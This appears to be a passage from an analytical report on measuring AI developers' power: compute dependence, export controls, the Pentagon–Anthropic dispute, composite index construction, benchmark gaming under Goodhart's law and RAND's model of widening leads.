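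These cases make a good argument for measuring adoption, but they are too few to establish how much better it predicts growth. Ding's testimony also contained a judgment that has aged badly. It quoted his view that China trailed in language models by "years, not months", whereas the best Chinese open-weight model is now about three months behind the best public closed one. That gap concerns invention, so its closing doesn't refute his claim about diffusion. China's push for open models might help with diffusion too, a possibility Ding discusses in Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*

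Ding limits his claim to economic growth. He accepts that invention may deserve more weight for military power, control of supply chains, and prestige. A few advanced weapons, or one component that nobody else can make, can matter long before a technology spreads through an economy. He adds that even in the military, fielding a new system first is different from getting every unit to use it.

The argument applies only partly to companies. A country benefits when its own businesses use a technology, even if a foreign company sells it. A developer benefits mainly through the price it charges. If a model saves a law firm $1,000 a month but competition holds the price to $100, the developer gets a tenth of the gain. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured only about 2% of the value their innovations created. A developer also makes its competitors more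 productive when it sells to them.

Ding's idea applies better within a developer. A laboratory whose whole staff uses its research agents may progress faster than one with a slightly better model that only a few teams use. The same is true of turning research into products, where Google lost time with its early chatbot. In both cases, an analyst could measure the number of weeks between a working prototype and general use.

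### Netscape

Netscape's decline shows how quickly a company can lose a dominant share when a competitor controls the route to its customers. Netscape's Navigator, the first web browser to reach a mass market, had more than 80% of browser use in January 1996, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 5%, according to Microsoft estimates that a federal judge cited in the antitrust case against Microsoft. By November 1997, Navigator had 55% and Internet Explorer had 36%. By 2002, Internet Explorer had over 90% and Netscape had a few percent.

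Microsoft gave its browser, Internet Explorer, away and included it with Windows, the operating system on most personal computers. Microsoft also pressed computer makers and internet providers to favor the browser. Internet Explorer had become a better product by 1997, but most people no longer had a reason to look for a browser. Netscape had charged many of its customers for Navigator, so it lost income as well as users to the free competitor. America Online agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998.

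Netscape's user numbers kept rising while its share fell, as BlackBerry's sales did a decade later. The judge found that Navigator's installed base in the United States grew from 15 million in 1996 to 33 million at the end of 1998. ChatGPT is in a somewhat similar position. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its share of app use fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in about a year while its audience kept growing. Navigator's share fell more slowly. Google also controls important routes to users, including its search engine, the Chrome browser and Android.

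But Google is weaker on phones than Microsoft was on personal computers, because many people use iPhones. Google also hasn't given its best product away. Rijo reports that since October 9 free Gemini accounts have lost the more capable Flash and Pro models and can use only Flash-Lite. OpenAI also earns money from subscribers who have stayed despite free alternatives. ChatGPT could still lose its lead, but a repeat of Netscape's collapse looks unlikely while Google keeps its better models for paying users.

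Business customers who reach models through an API are less exposed to such defaults because their engineers choose a model deliberately. For a simple task, switching may require changing only the model's name and the address that requests go to. A company with a complicated agent also has to rewrite instructions and repeat its tests, which can take weeks. The ease of switching makes Anthropic's large share of token spending less secure than Navigator's 80% may have looked in 1996, but it also means a competitor has to win those customers with a better or cheaper model. That could change if cloud companies made one developer's models the default in software their customers already use. An analyst should therefore record who controls the default next to every market share figure.

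## Counting dependence on suppliers and governments

Two developers can use the same number of chips and still differ greatly in power if another company or a government can take one developer's chips away. Counts of compute, revenue and users miss this difference because they don't record whose permission a developer needs to keep what it has.

An analyst can estimate a developer's dependence in four steps:

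1. List what the developer needs and could not replace within a year.
2. Name who controls each item, including anyone who can give the controller orders.
3. Find out how quickly the controller could withdraw it.
4. Estimate what withdrawal would cost the controller, because a threat is more believable when it is cheap to carry out.

For compute, the first three steps give a number. Measure the loss in fleet-months, where one fleet-month is a month's use of all the developer's chips:

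Fleet-months lost = share of compute withdrawn × (months to replace it − months of notice)

Suppose a supplier provides a fifth of a developer's compute, can leave with three months' notice and would take a year to replace. If it left, the developer would go nine months without that compute and lose 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 fleet-months. With a year's notice, the developer would lose nothing.

Renting from several suppliers limits the harm any one can do. Suppose a developer would lose nine fleet-months if all its suppliers left, and each supplier has a 5% chance of leaving in a given year. The developer's expected loss is 0.45 fleet-months whether it rents from one supplier or equally from five. But a single supplier could threaten a loss of all nine fleet-months, while each of the five could threaten only 1.8. Using five suppliers doesn't give this protection against a government that can order all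 of them to leave.

### Owning chips and renting them

Google DeepMind mostly uses chips that Google owns, so no outside company can switch them off. But Google decides how many of them DeepMind gets, and it rents others to DeepMind's competitor Anthropic. The power from owning chips therefore belongs to Google's management more than to DeepMind. Google and DeepMind should count as one developer when comparing them with rivals, but not when measuring what DeepMind's leaders could do on their own.

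Google still depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make the chips it designs. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that American dominance in AI chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on single suppliers of some equipment and materials. Losing TSMC would hurt every leading American developer, so it would slow their growth more than it would change their ranking. The companies with the most chips already running would keep their lead for longer.

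Anthropic rents its compute. Its main suppliers in 2025 were Amazon and Google, and Epoch AI adds SpaceX and CoreWeave for 2026. Google and SpaceX also compete with Anthropic. SpaceX seems the supplier most able to end its rental, because it has to give only 90 days' notice and its own AI lab could use the chips. But it would lose the rent until it found another customer or a profitable use for them.

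Amazon would find it much harder to cut Anthropic off. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If those chips accounted for half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts, as Epoch AI considers plausible, Anthropic was using about 58% of them. Few other customers have software ready to run on Trainium2, so Amazon would struggle to rent that many chips to someone else. Amazon also held Anthropic notes worth roughly $100 billion after the May funding round, and they would lose much of their value if Anthropic lost its chips.

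A large customer therefore has power over its cloud provider. The provider still has more, because Amazon would survive losing Anthropic's payments, while Anthropic might not survive suddenly losing half its compute.

### OpenAI's terms with Microsoft

OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft shows how a developer that rents its computing can use this power. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and later became its only cloud provider. The two companies ended that exclusivity in January 2025, but Microsoft kept the sole right to host OpenAI's API under a contract running through 2030 (Microsoft, 2025). Other companies building on OpenAI's models had to reach them through Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

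On April 27, 2026, the companies announced new terms, at least their third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Microsoft lists the main changes:

| | Before | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell its API | Azure only | Any cloud, though products normally ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
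| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI seems to have had considerable leverage, since it already had deals with Amazon and Google before Microsoft gave its permission (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). The new terms ended the possibility that Microsoft would sue over the Amazon agreement, according to index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*. Microsoft could have tried to enforce its rights in court, but OpenAI was one of its largest customers and Microsoft owned a large stake in it.

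In exchange for giving up its exclusivity, Microsoft stopped sharing revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). It can also keep using OpenAI's models until 2032, so OpenAI can't threaten to take them away before then. The new terms made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for access to customers, but Microsoft kept access to the models, which it needed most from OpenAI.

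OpenAI's purchases also matter to Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI's cloud providers. In its annual report, Nvidia says a meaningful amount of its revenue came from one "AI research and deployment company" buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

### Chip rules and Moonshot

A government can cut off a foreign developer's access to chips by putting pressure on the companies that rent them to it. American export controls already stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but Chinese developers could rent them in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this practice. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS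 2026).

Under the rule, a company needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

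One H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units

Threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using more than 1,500 times as much compute as the threshold. A Chinese developer therefore couldn't train a frontier model while staying under it, and splitting the work among linked data centers wouldn't help, because the rule adds their compute together. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future chips.

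Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A follower's average lag is roughly its lag at release plus half the time between releases. Kimi K3 was about three months behind when it came out. If later models are also three months behind at release and we ignore smaller updates, doubling the interval would raise Moonshot's average lag from about six months to nine. With less compute, new models might also be further behind at release.

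This is a forecast, and the chip rule's effect is hard to separate from that of the American developers' action against distillation. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but The Business Times reports that better safeguards against distillation had already helped to delay it. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that the company says matches models three to four times its size. Efficiency gains like this would reduce Z.ai's dependence on rented chips.

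The rule costs the US government little directly. The data centers that rent out the chips lose the income, and in November the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, as Asian data centers looked for American customers. Because others bear the loss, the government can carry out its threat more easily than Amazon could carry out a threat to cut off Anthropic.

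Estimates of this dependence need a date, because American policy changed direction within the year. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a license to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China. In May, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries still needed licenses for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The November rule added license requirements for five countries, including Thailand.

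### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a government using its powers against an American developer in 2026. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those bans. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress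 created to deal with sabotage by adversaries. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its models without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

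The Pentagon's spending gave it little leverage, since the $200 million agreement was worth about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. The order to contractors was far more dangerous to Anthropic. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main cloud providers, also sell cloud services to the military, so the order, read literally, would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Like the chip rule, the order worked by threatening the companies that the developer relied on.

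The courts have disagreed about the measures. Judge Rita Lin suspended them on March 26 and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law. An appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and Morse expects it to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

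By Dahl's definition, the Pentagon had little power over Anthropic's two restrictions, because Anthropic kept them. Anthropic's revenue also more than doubled between the first and second quarters, but Lin had suspended most of the measures by then, so the growth is weak evidence of what a full ban would have done.

The effect on other developers may be larger but is harder to see, because a developer that quietly accepts the Pentagon's terms to avoid the same treatment leaves no court record. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the September ruling creates uncertainty for contractors.

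Export controls can work faster than a purchasing ban. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 model for all users under export controls, days after launching it, because someone had found a way around the model's safeguards.

### When governments need developers

The dispute also shows how much a government can depend on a developer. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Agencies sought out the company, despite the president's order to drop it, because Mythos was ahead in finding software flaws.

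But the Pentagon could replace Claude fairly quickly because it had other suppliers. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of the switch by June. At a steady pace, the whole switch would take about half a year.

Anthropic also couldn't threaten a sudden shutdown because, according to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic can't access, alter or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. It could only withhold the next model. At the current pace of improvement, a six-month-old model can handle tasks only about a third as long as the newest model can, so the government would fall behind unless a competitor supplied a better one.

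Developers also influence governments by lobbying, but their spending is a poor measure of that influence. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, compared with OpenAI's $1.8 million, but much of Meta's lobbying concerned social media. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, but several members of Congress had also urged him to reject it, so the veto might have happened anyway. A year later he signed a narrower law that Anthropic supported. Developers probably influenced both outcomes, but nobody can say by how much.

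A better record of influence would list each proposed rule, the position each developer took before the decision, and the changes between the first draft and the final text. Changes that only one developer wanted are the strongest evidence of that developer's influence.

### Three developers compared

The table applies the procedure to three developers' access to compute: one whose parent company owns its chips, one that rents chips in its own country, and one that rents them abroad. The estimated losses are upper limits for one year and assume the developer finds no replacement in that time.

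| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can't replace within a year | New chips for Google's data centers | Amazon's Trainium2 capacity | Advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers |
| Who controls it | TSMC, and the governments that can restrict its exports | Amazon | Overseas landlords, under pressure from the US government |
| How fast they could withdraw it | New deliveries could stop quickly, but existing chips would keep running | Unknown | About 90 days for existing services |
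| Cost to the party withdrawing it | Very high for TSMC | High: lost rent, idle chips and a damaged investment | Low for the US government, higher for landlords |
| Most it could lose in a year | Almost none of its current compute | 6 fleet-months, if Amazon supplies half its compute and gives no notice | 9 fleet-months, if all its compute is overseas |
| Main lever its own government has | Antitrust law, which a judge used in 2025 to ban exclusive deals for distributing Gemini | Purchasing bans and export controls | Chinese regulation of AI models and data |
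| Overall dependence | Low | Moderate | High |

Anthropic could lose almost as much as Moonshot, but it is less dependent overall because Amazon would itself lose a lot by cutting Anthropic off. The US government has little reason not to cut off Moonshot, and its policy already aims to do so. The estimate for Anthropic also uses its suppliers at the end of 2025, and Amazon's share has probably fallen since Anthropic added SpaceX and CoreWeave.

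The largest gap in these estimates is missing information about contract terms. If Amazon had to give Anthropic a year's notice, the six fleet-months in the table would fall to zero. Outsiders also seldom know who gets chips first in a shortage, whether a supplier can move a developer's chips to its own laboratory, or what happens if another company buys the developer. Even announced terms can be vague. CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share* notes that the cap on OpenAI's payments is unspecified, and the companies did not define what shipping "first" on Azure means.

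An analyst who doesn't know the notice period should calculate the loss for both the shortest and longest plausible periods. Stock market filings reveal some terms, as Anthropic's did for its chip debt. Lawsuits can reveal more, including threats both sides would have preferred to keep private. The Pentagon's emails about its negotiations with Anthropic are public because Anthropic sued.

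## Combining the measures into one judgement

An analyst who has estimated a developer's compute, revenue, models, users and dependence can combine the figures into a single score, called an index, or list them side by side in a profile. An index gives a clear ranking, but the ranking depends on how its builder converts and weighs the figures. A profile avoids most of those choices and leaves readers to decide how much each figure matters.

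The standard guide to building indexes is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The OECD and the European Commission's research center wrote it for comparing countries, but its methods also work for companies. The handbook leaves open whether to build an index at all, and notes that people who prefer separate measures object mainly to the weights, which they consider arbitrary.

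### Scales and weights

Chips, dollars and test scores have different units, so the first step is to put them on a common scale, or normalize them. One method expresses each value as a percentage of the leader's. Another, called min-max, gives the lowest value 0 and the highest 100:

Min-max score = 100 × (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

By Epoch AI's central estimates, Anthropic had 68% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. But Anthropic's min-max score among Epoch AI's five developers is only 51 out of 100, because min-max scaling gives the developer with the least compute, SpaceXAI, a score of zero.

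The choice of scale matters even more for model scores, which are close together. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index and GPT-6.2 Astra about 62. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). As percentages of the leader's score, these are 100, 95 and 94, so model scores would hardly affect the ranking of the three companies. On the min-max scale they are 100, 25 and 0, a spread wide enough that model scores could decide the ranking.

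The next step is to weight the measures. Many indexes weight them equally, but the OECD handbook points out that this is also a choice, and that all weights are value judgements. When an index adds up scores, the weights determine how large a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another. With equal weights, a developer that loses ten points on compute can make up for it by gaining ten on revenue. An analyst should therefore ask how much extra revenue would really make up for a given loss of compute, which is a more precise question than which of the two is more important.

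Because nobody knows the right weights, the handbook recommends a sensitivity check, which means recalculating the index with other plausible choices. It applied five weighting methods to a United Nations index of technology in 23 countries. Finland came first or tied for first every time, so its lead is a real finding. Norway's rank depends mostly on the method, since it ranged from fifth to 16th.

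### Adding or multiplying

An index that adds scores lets a huge valuation hide a lack of compute. Here are two invented developers, with each figure as a percentage of the leader's:

| | Valuation | Best model | Compute | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 100 | 60 | 5 | 55 | 31 |
| Developer B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The average adds the three scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

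Developer A: (100 × 60 × 5)^(1/3) ≈ 31

Developer A comes out ahead if we average the scores but far behind if we take their geometric mean. If it doubled its compute score from 5 to 10, its average would rise by less than two points, but its geometric mean would rise by eight. The geometric mean is therefore more sensitive to a developer's weakest measure.

Whether to add or multiply the measures depends on whether a developer can turn one resource into another in time. Adding is reasonable for long-term comparisons, because a developer with a high valuation can get more chips within a year or so. Anthropic, for example, expanded its fleet by almost a quarter with a single rental from SpaceX. Multiplying is better for judging what a developer can do in the next few months or during a chip shortage. Tadepalli's formula for research progress multiplies labor by compute, since researchers without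 chips can't run experiments.

But when measures are multiplied, a score at or near zero on one of them lowers the result too much. OpenAI owned almost no chips at the end of 2025, so an index that multiplied by chips owned would show it as nearly powerless, even though it probably used more compute than any other developer. Min-max scores are also unsuitable for multiplying, because they always give the last-placed developer a zero.

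### Double counting

Valuation, revenue and compute increase one another. Anthropic's sales increased its valuation, which helped it raise money for chips to serve more customers. An index that weights valuation, revenue, compute and model quality equally therefore puts three quarters of its weight on one commercial cycle.

Three measures that agree may also provide little more evidence than one. Suppose each measures power with a random error of the same size, and the correlation between any two errors is r. Averaging n such measures is then as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

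Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is 0, three measures count as three. If r is 0.8, they count as 1.15.

Double counting is a problem when measures share the same errors. A high correlation between their values doesn't prove that they do, because two accurate measures of power would also agree. The OECD handbook gives the example of two measures of how businesses use technology, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website. Their correlation was 0.88, but they might still capture different things. A practical test is to look for an event that could distort several measures at once. For example, a short-lived craze for one AI product could raise a developer's sales, share price and chip orders without giving it much lasting power.

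Analysts usually group related measures before weighting them, so that an area doesn't count for more just because it has more measures. Artificial Analysis gives 25% of its Intelligence Index to each of four areas, although one area has three tests and the others have two. An index of developers could similarly have one group for compute and money, one for models, one for customers and one for dependence on suppliers and governments. The analyst should still look inside each group, because related measures are most informative when they disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic rank in opposite orders on compute and revenue, and a combined score would hide that.

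### A backtest on five developers

To test compute as a predictor, we can rank Epoch AI's five developers by the chips they used at the end of 2025 and compare that with the ranking of their best public models in November 2026. Artificial Analysis put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third. The order of Meta and SpaceXAI is less certain. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports scores of 1659 for Meta's Muse Wonder and 1638 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 on a test of office work. That suggests Meta was fourth, but the test is a weak guide to the overall order because Google, which ranked third, scored only 1609 with Gemini 4 Carbon.

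| Developer | Chips used, end of 2025 | Chips owned, end of 2025 | Best public model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 4–5 (tied) | 2 |
| Google | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4–5 (tied) | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Correlation with model ranking | 0.7 | −0.6 | |

The rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Where d is the difference between a developer's two ranks and n is the number of developers:

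Rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For chips used, OpenAI and Google are each one place off and Anthropic is two places off, so the sum of d² is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6:

1 − 6 × 6 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.7

Five developers can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 14 of them give a correlation of 0.7 or more, so a random order would give a correlation that high about 12% of the time. If SpaceXAI's best model was really better than Meta's, the correlation is 0.6, and a random order would give at least that 18% of the time.

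The result also depends heavily on the month. In August 2026, SpaceXAI's newest model was level with OpenAI's best and behind only Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). For August, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.1 or −0.1, depending on whether Google or Meta was fourth. The result also varies with the choice of test. Kan and colleagues ranked OpenAI's model first in November, and if the rest of the order stayed the same, the correlation would be 0.9. A fairer backtest would average results over several months and tests.

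Chips owned predicted the later model ranking much less well than chips used. The correlation is −0.6, allowing for the tie between OpenAI and Anthropic, which owned almost none. With five cases this could also be chance, but the difference makes sense because a model trains equally well on rented chips. Chips owned were a better guide to the power that comes from supplying other developers, since Google and SpaceX both came to rent chips to Anthropic.

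The sample contains only developers that were already large, so it is hard to tell how much a small one can do. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1678 on the office test, higher than Meta's and SpaceXAI's models, although all Chinese companies together owned only about a million H100e. If we add Moonshot in last place for compute and fourth place for models, the correlation falls slightly, to 0.66.

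### A profile for late 2026

The table gives a range for each figure that has one. Some ranges reflect errors in the estimates, while others reflect different accounting methods or changes over recent months.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used, end of 2025 (H100e) | 1.3–2.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion or more | $14–17 billion | No separate figure |
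| Operating result, third quarter | −$13.5 billion to −$10.9 billion | −$0.6 billion to +$1.4 billion | No separate figure |
| Valuation | $0.85–1.25 trillion | $1.5–2.0 trillion | Part of Alphabet |
| Place among the three on the Intelligence Index, September–November | 1–3 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Monthly users | 1.1–1.6 billion | 0.25–0.35 billion | 0.7–1.0 billion |
| Share of firms' token spending, September–October | 35–44% | 51–61% | About 2% |
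| Most compute it could lose in a year | Unknown; it rents from several companies | 0–6 fleet-months | Almost none |

OpenAI's revenue could be higher than $10 billion if it were counted using Anthropic's accounting method. The top of each range for users assumes that Sensor Tower undercounts ChatGPT's and Claude's users as much as Gemini's. Rankings on the Intelligence Index changed quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) had OpenAI tied with Anthropic for first in early September, but by late October OpenAI was third, behind Anthropic and a Google model that only selected users could try.

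One developer ranks above another under every set of weights only if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. If it scores lower on any measure, an analyst can reverse the ranking by giving that measure enough weight.

No ranking of these three developers passes this test. Anthropic leads OpenAI in revenue, valuation and business spending, OpenAI leads in users and probably in compute, and Google depends least on suppliers. Even with equal weights, the order of OpenAI and Anthropic depends on how customers are measured. Suppose an index averages compute, revenue, model score and customers, each as a percentage of the higher of the two companies' figures. If "customers" means monthly users, OpenAI leads by 89 to 73. If it means businesses' spending on tokens, Anthropic leads by 92 to 78. If the customer score combines both, OpenAI leads when users make up more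 than about 47% of it. Someone worried about influence over public opinion might reasonably give users more weight than that, while someone worried about control of the economy might give them less.

Comparisons with developers outside the top three are more stable. Google is ahead of Meta and SpaceXAI in chips used, chips owned and model scores, so any index of those measures would rank it above them. The main doubt is about chips used, because if the errors in Epoch AI's estimates are independent, there is about a one in eight chance that Meta's laboratory had more compute than Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic lead SpaceXAI in compute, models and paying businesses, but SpaceXAI has its own chips, so an index that gave enough weight to independence could rank it above them.

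All three leaders are ahead of Moonshot in compute, model scores and secure access to chips. Only a heavy weight on something like free downloads would put Moonshot above any of them in a combined ranking. The evidence for a leading group of three is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any order within it.

### Goodhart's law

Developers have a reason to improve any figure that investors, customers or regulators watch, whether or not doing so makes the developers more powerful. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government tries to use it for control.

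In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had submitted an unreleased version tuned for conversation. The version people could download came 32nd when it was ranked later. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the launch.

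Testing many versions raises the best score even if none is better than the others. If each score has a standard error of ten points, the highest score among 27 equally good versions will be about 20 points too high on average. An analyst who used the LMArena ranking to estimate Meta's capability lag would have put Meta much closer to the leaders than its public model was.

A developer can also change a figure just by changing its prices. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) calculated that Google's model cost $1.99 per task with a temporary launch discount and $3.98 without it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the same score, cost $3.26, so Google's model was 39% cheaper at the discounted price and 22% more expensive at the standard one. Launch discounts are common, and there is no sign that Google was trying to influence the comparison. But an analyst who recorded only the first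 price would have thought Google had a lasting cost advantage. Artificial Analysis used standard prices in its charts the following month.

Keeping test questions or answers private makes it harder for developers to inflate their scores, and Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on such tests. For other measures, an analyst can rely more on figures that a developer can't easily adjust, such as audited revenue instead of run rate, or satellite images of operating data centers instead of announced capacity.

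These defenses can make it harder to compare scores over time. Four days after Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the gap between the best open and closed models on the Intelligence Index to three points, Artificial Analysis introduced new tests, and the gap went back to 12 points even though neither model had changed. Anyone who changes the measures in an index of developers should recalculate earlier years with the new method, or at least publish one year's results under both.

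### Who should choose the weights

The best argument for a single index is that people pay attention to it. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, helped persuade governments to look beyond income when judging a country's progress. A yearly index of AI developers could create public pressure if one company began to gain a large lead over the rest. If its method stayed fixed, the index would also be easier to compare over time than a table with eight rows.

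The main argument against an index is false precision. Scores such as "OpenAI 89, Anthropic 73" look like measurements, but one defensible change to the index reverses their order. A single score can also distract from a serious weakness, such as dependence on a supplier that could withdraw half of a developer's chips.

Experts could make the choice of weights less arbitrary. The proposal for an AI Power Disparity Index recommends the Delphi method, in which people from AI companies, universities, governments and civil society answer several rounds of questions about what to measure and how. The organizers summarize the answers after each round, and the experts revise their answers until the answers stop changing much. The experts stay anonymous to one another, which is useful because a professor may be reluctant to disagree openly with a company that funds the university's research. The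 result would include a profile of each group's power, ratings for each pair of groups, and a written report explaining both.

The OECD handbook describes a simple method for setting the weights, called budget allocation. Each expert divides 100 points among the measures, and each measure's weight is the average number of points it receives. The handbook recommends experts who know the whole subject over specialists in one measure, and warns that people find it hard to divide points among more than about ten measures. The OECD also consulted an expert group on the variables and weights for its Fiscal Advocacy Index.

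Expert weights may reflect reputation, like the surveys of Canadians that researchers once used to check power formulas. Employees of a developer with a lot of compute may also think compute is especially important. The handbook adds that experts sometimes give points to whatever seems most urgent rather than to what contributes most.

Choosing the weights that best predicted past outcomes would, in principle, avoid relying on opinion, but it requires many more cases than five developers. With eight measures and only five developers, some set of weights will almost always fit the past perfectly if weights can take any value, including negative ones, so a perfect fit is very little evidence that the weights are right.

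Organizers should therefore publish each expert's weights and the ranking those weights produce, along with the average. If 11 of 20 experts' weights put Anthropic first and 9 put OpenAI first, the two are nearly tied, and the index should give both a rank of "first or second". If all 20 put Google above Meta, readers can have more confidence in that order, although the experts could all be wrong about which measures matter.

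## When a lead grows instead of shrinking

The size of a developer's lead is a poor guide to its future power unless we also know whether the lead is growing. If one developer is 50% ahead of its rival but the lead halves every year, it will be 12.5% ahead after two years. A developer that starts 10% ahead and doubles its lead every year will be 40% ahead by then.

Leads in technology have usually shrunk. In the late 18th century Britain had the world's best textile machinery, and Parliament banned the export of the machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, left anyway in 1789 and was soon spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island.

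Economists call it convergence when gaps shrink over time and divergence when they grow. Which happens depends on whether followers can copy faster than the leader can build on the benefits of being ahead, such as data from more users and money for more chips.

### RAND's model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, whose AI can do any job a person can. In this model, the leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedback keeps widening its lead, so that nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance in time.

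The model measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of zero means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| x | Technology gap: how much more productive the leader's technology is | |
| z | Deployment gap: how much more the leader uses AI in its economy | |
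| h | Hardware gap: how much more equipment and energy the leader has for running AI | |
| y | Income gap | |
| β | Learning: how much wider deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Pull: how much better technology expands deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Reinvestment: how much higher income expands hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
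| a | Yearly decay rate of the technology gap | −0.50 to 0.30 |
| b | Yearly decay rate of the deployment gap | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| c | Yearly decay rate of the hardware gap | 0.10 to 0.37 |

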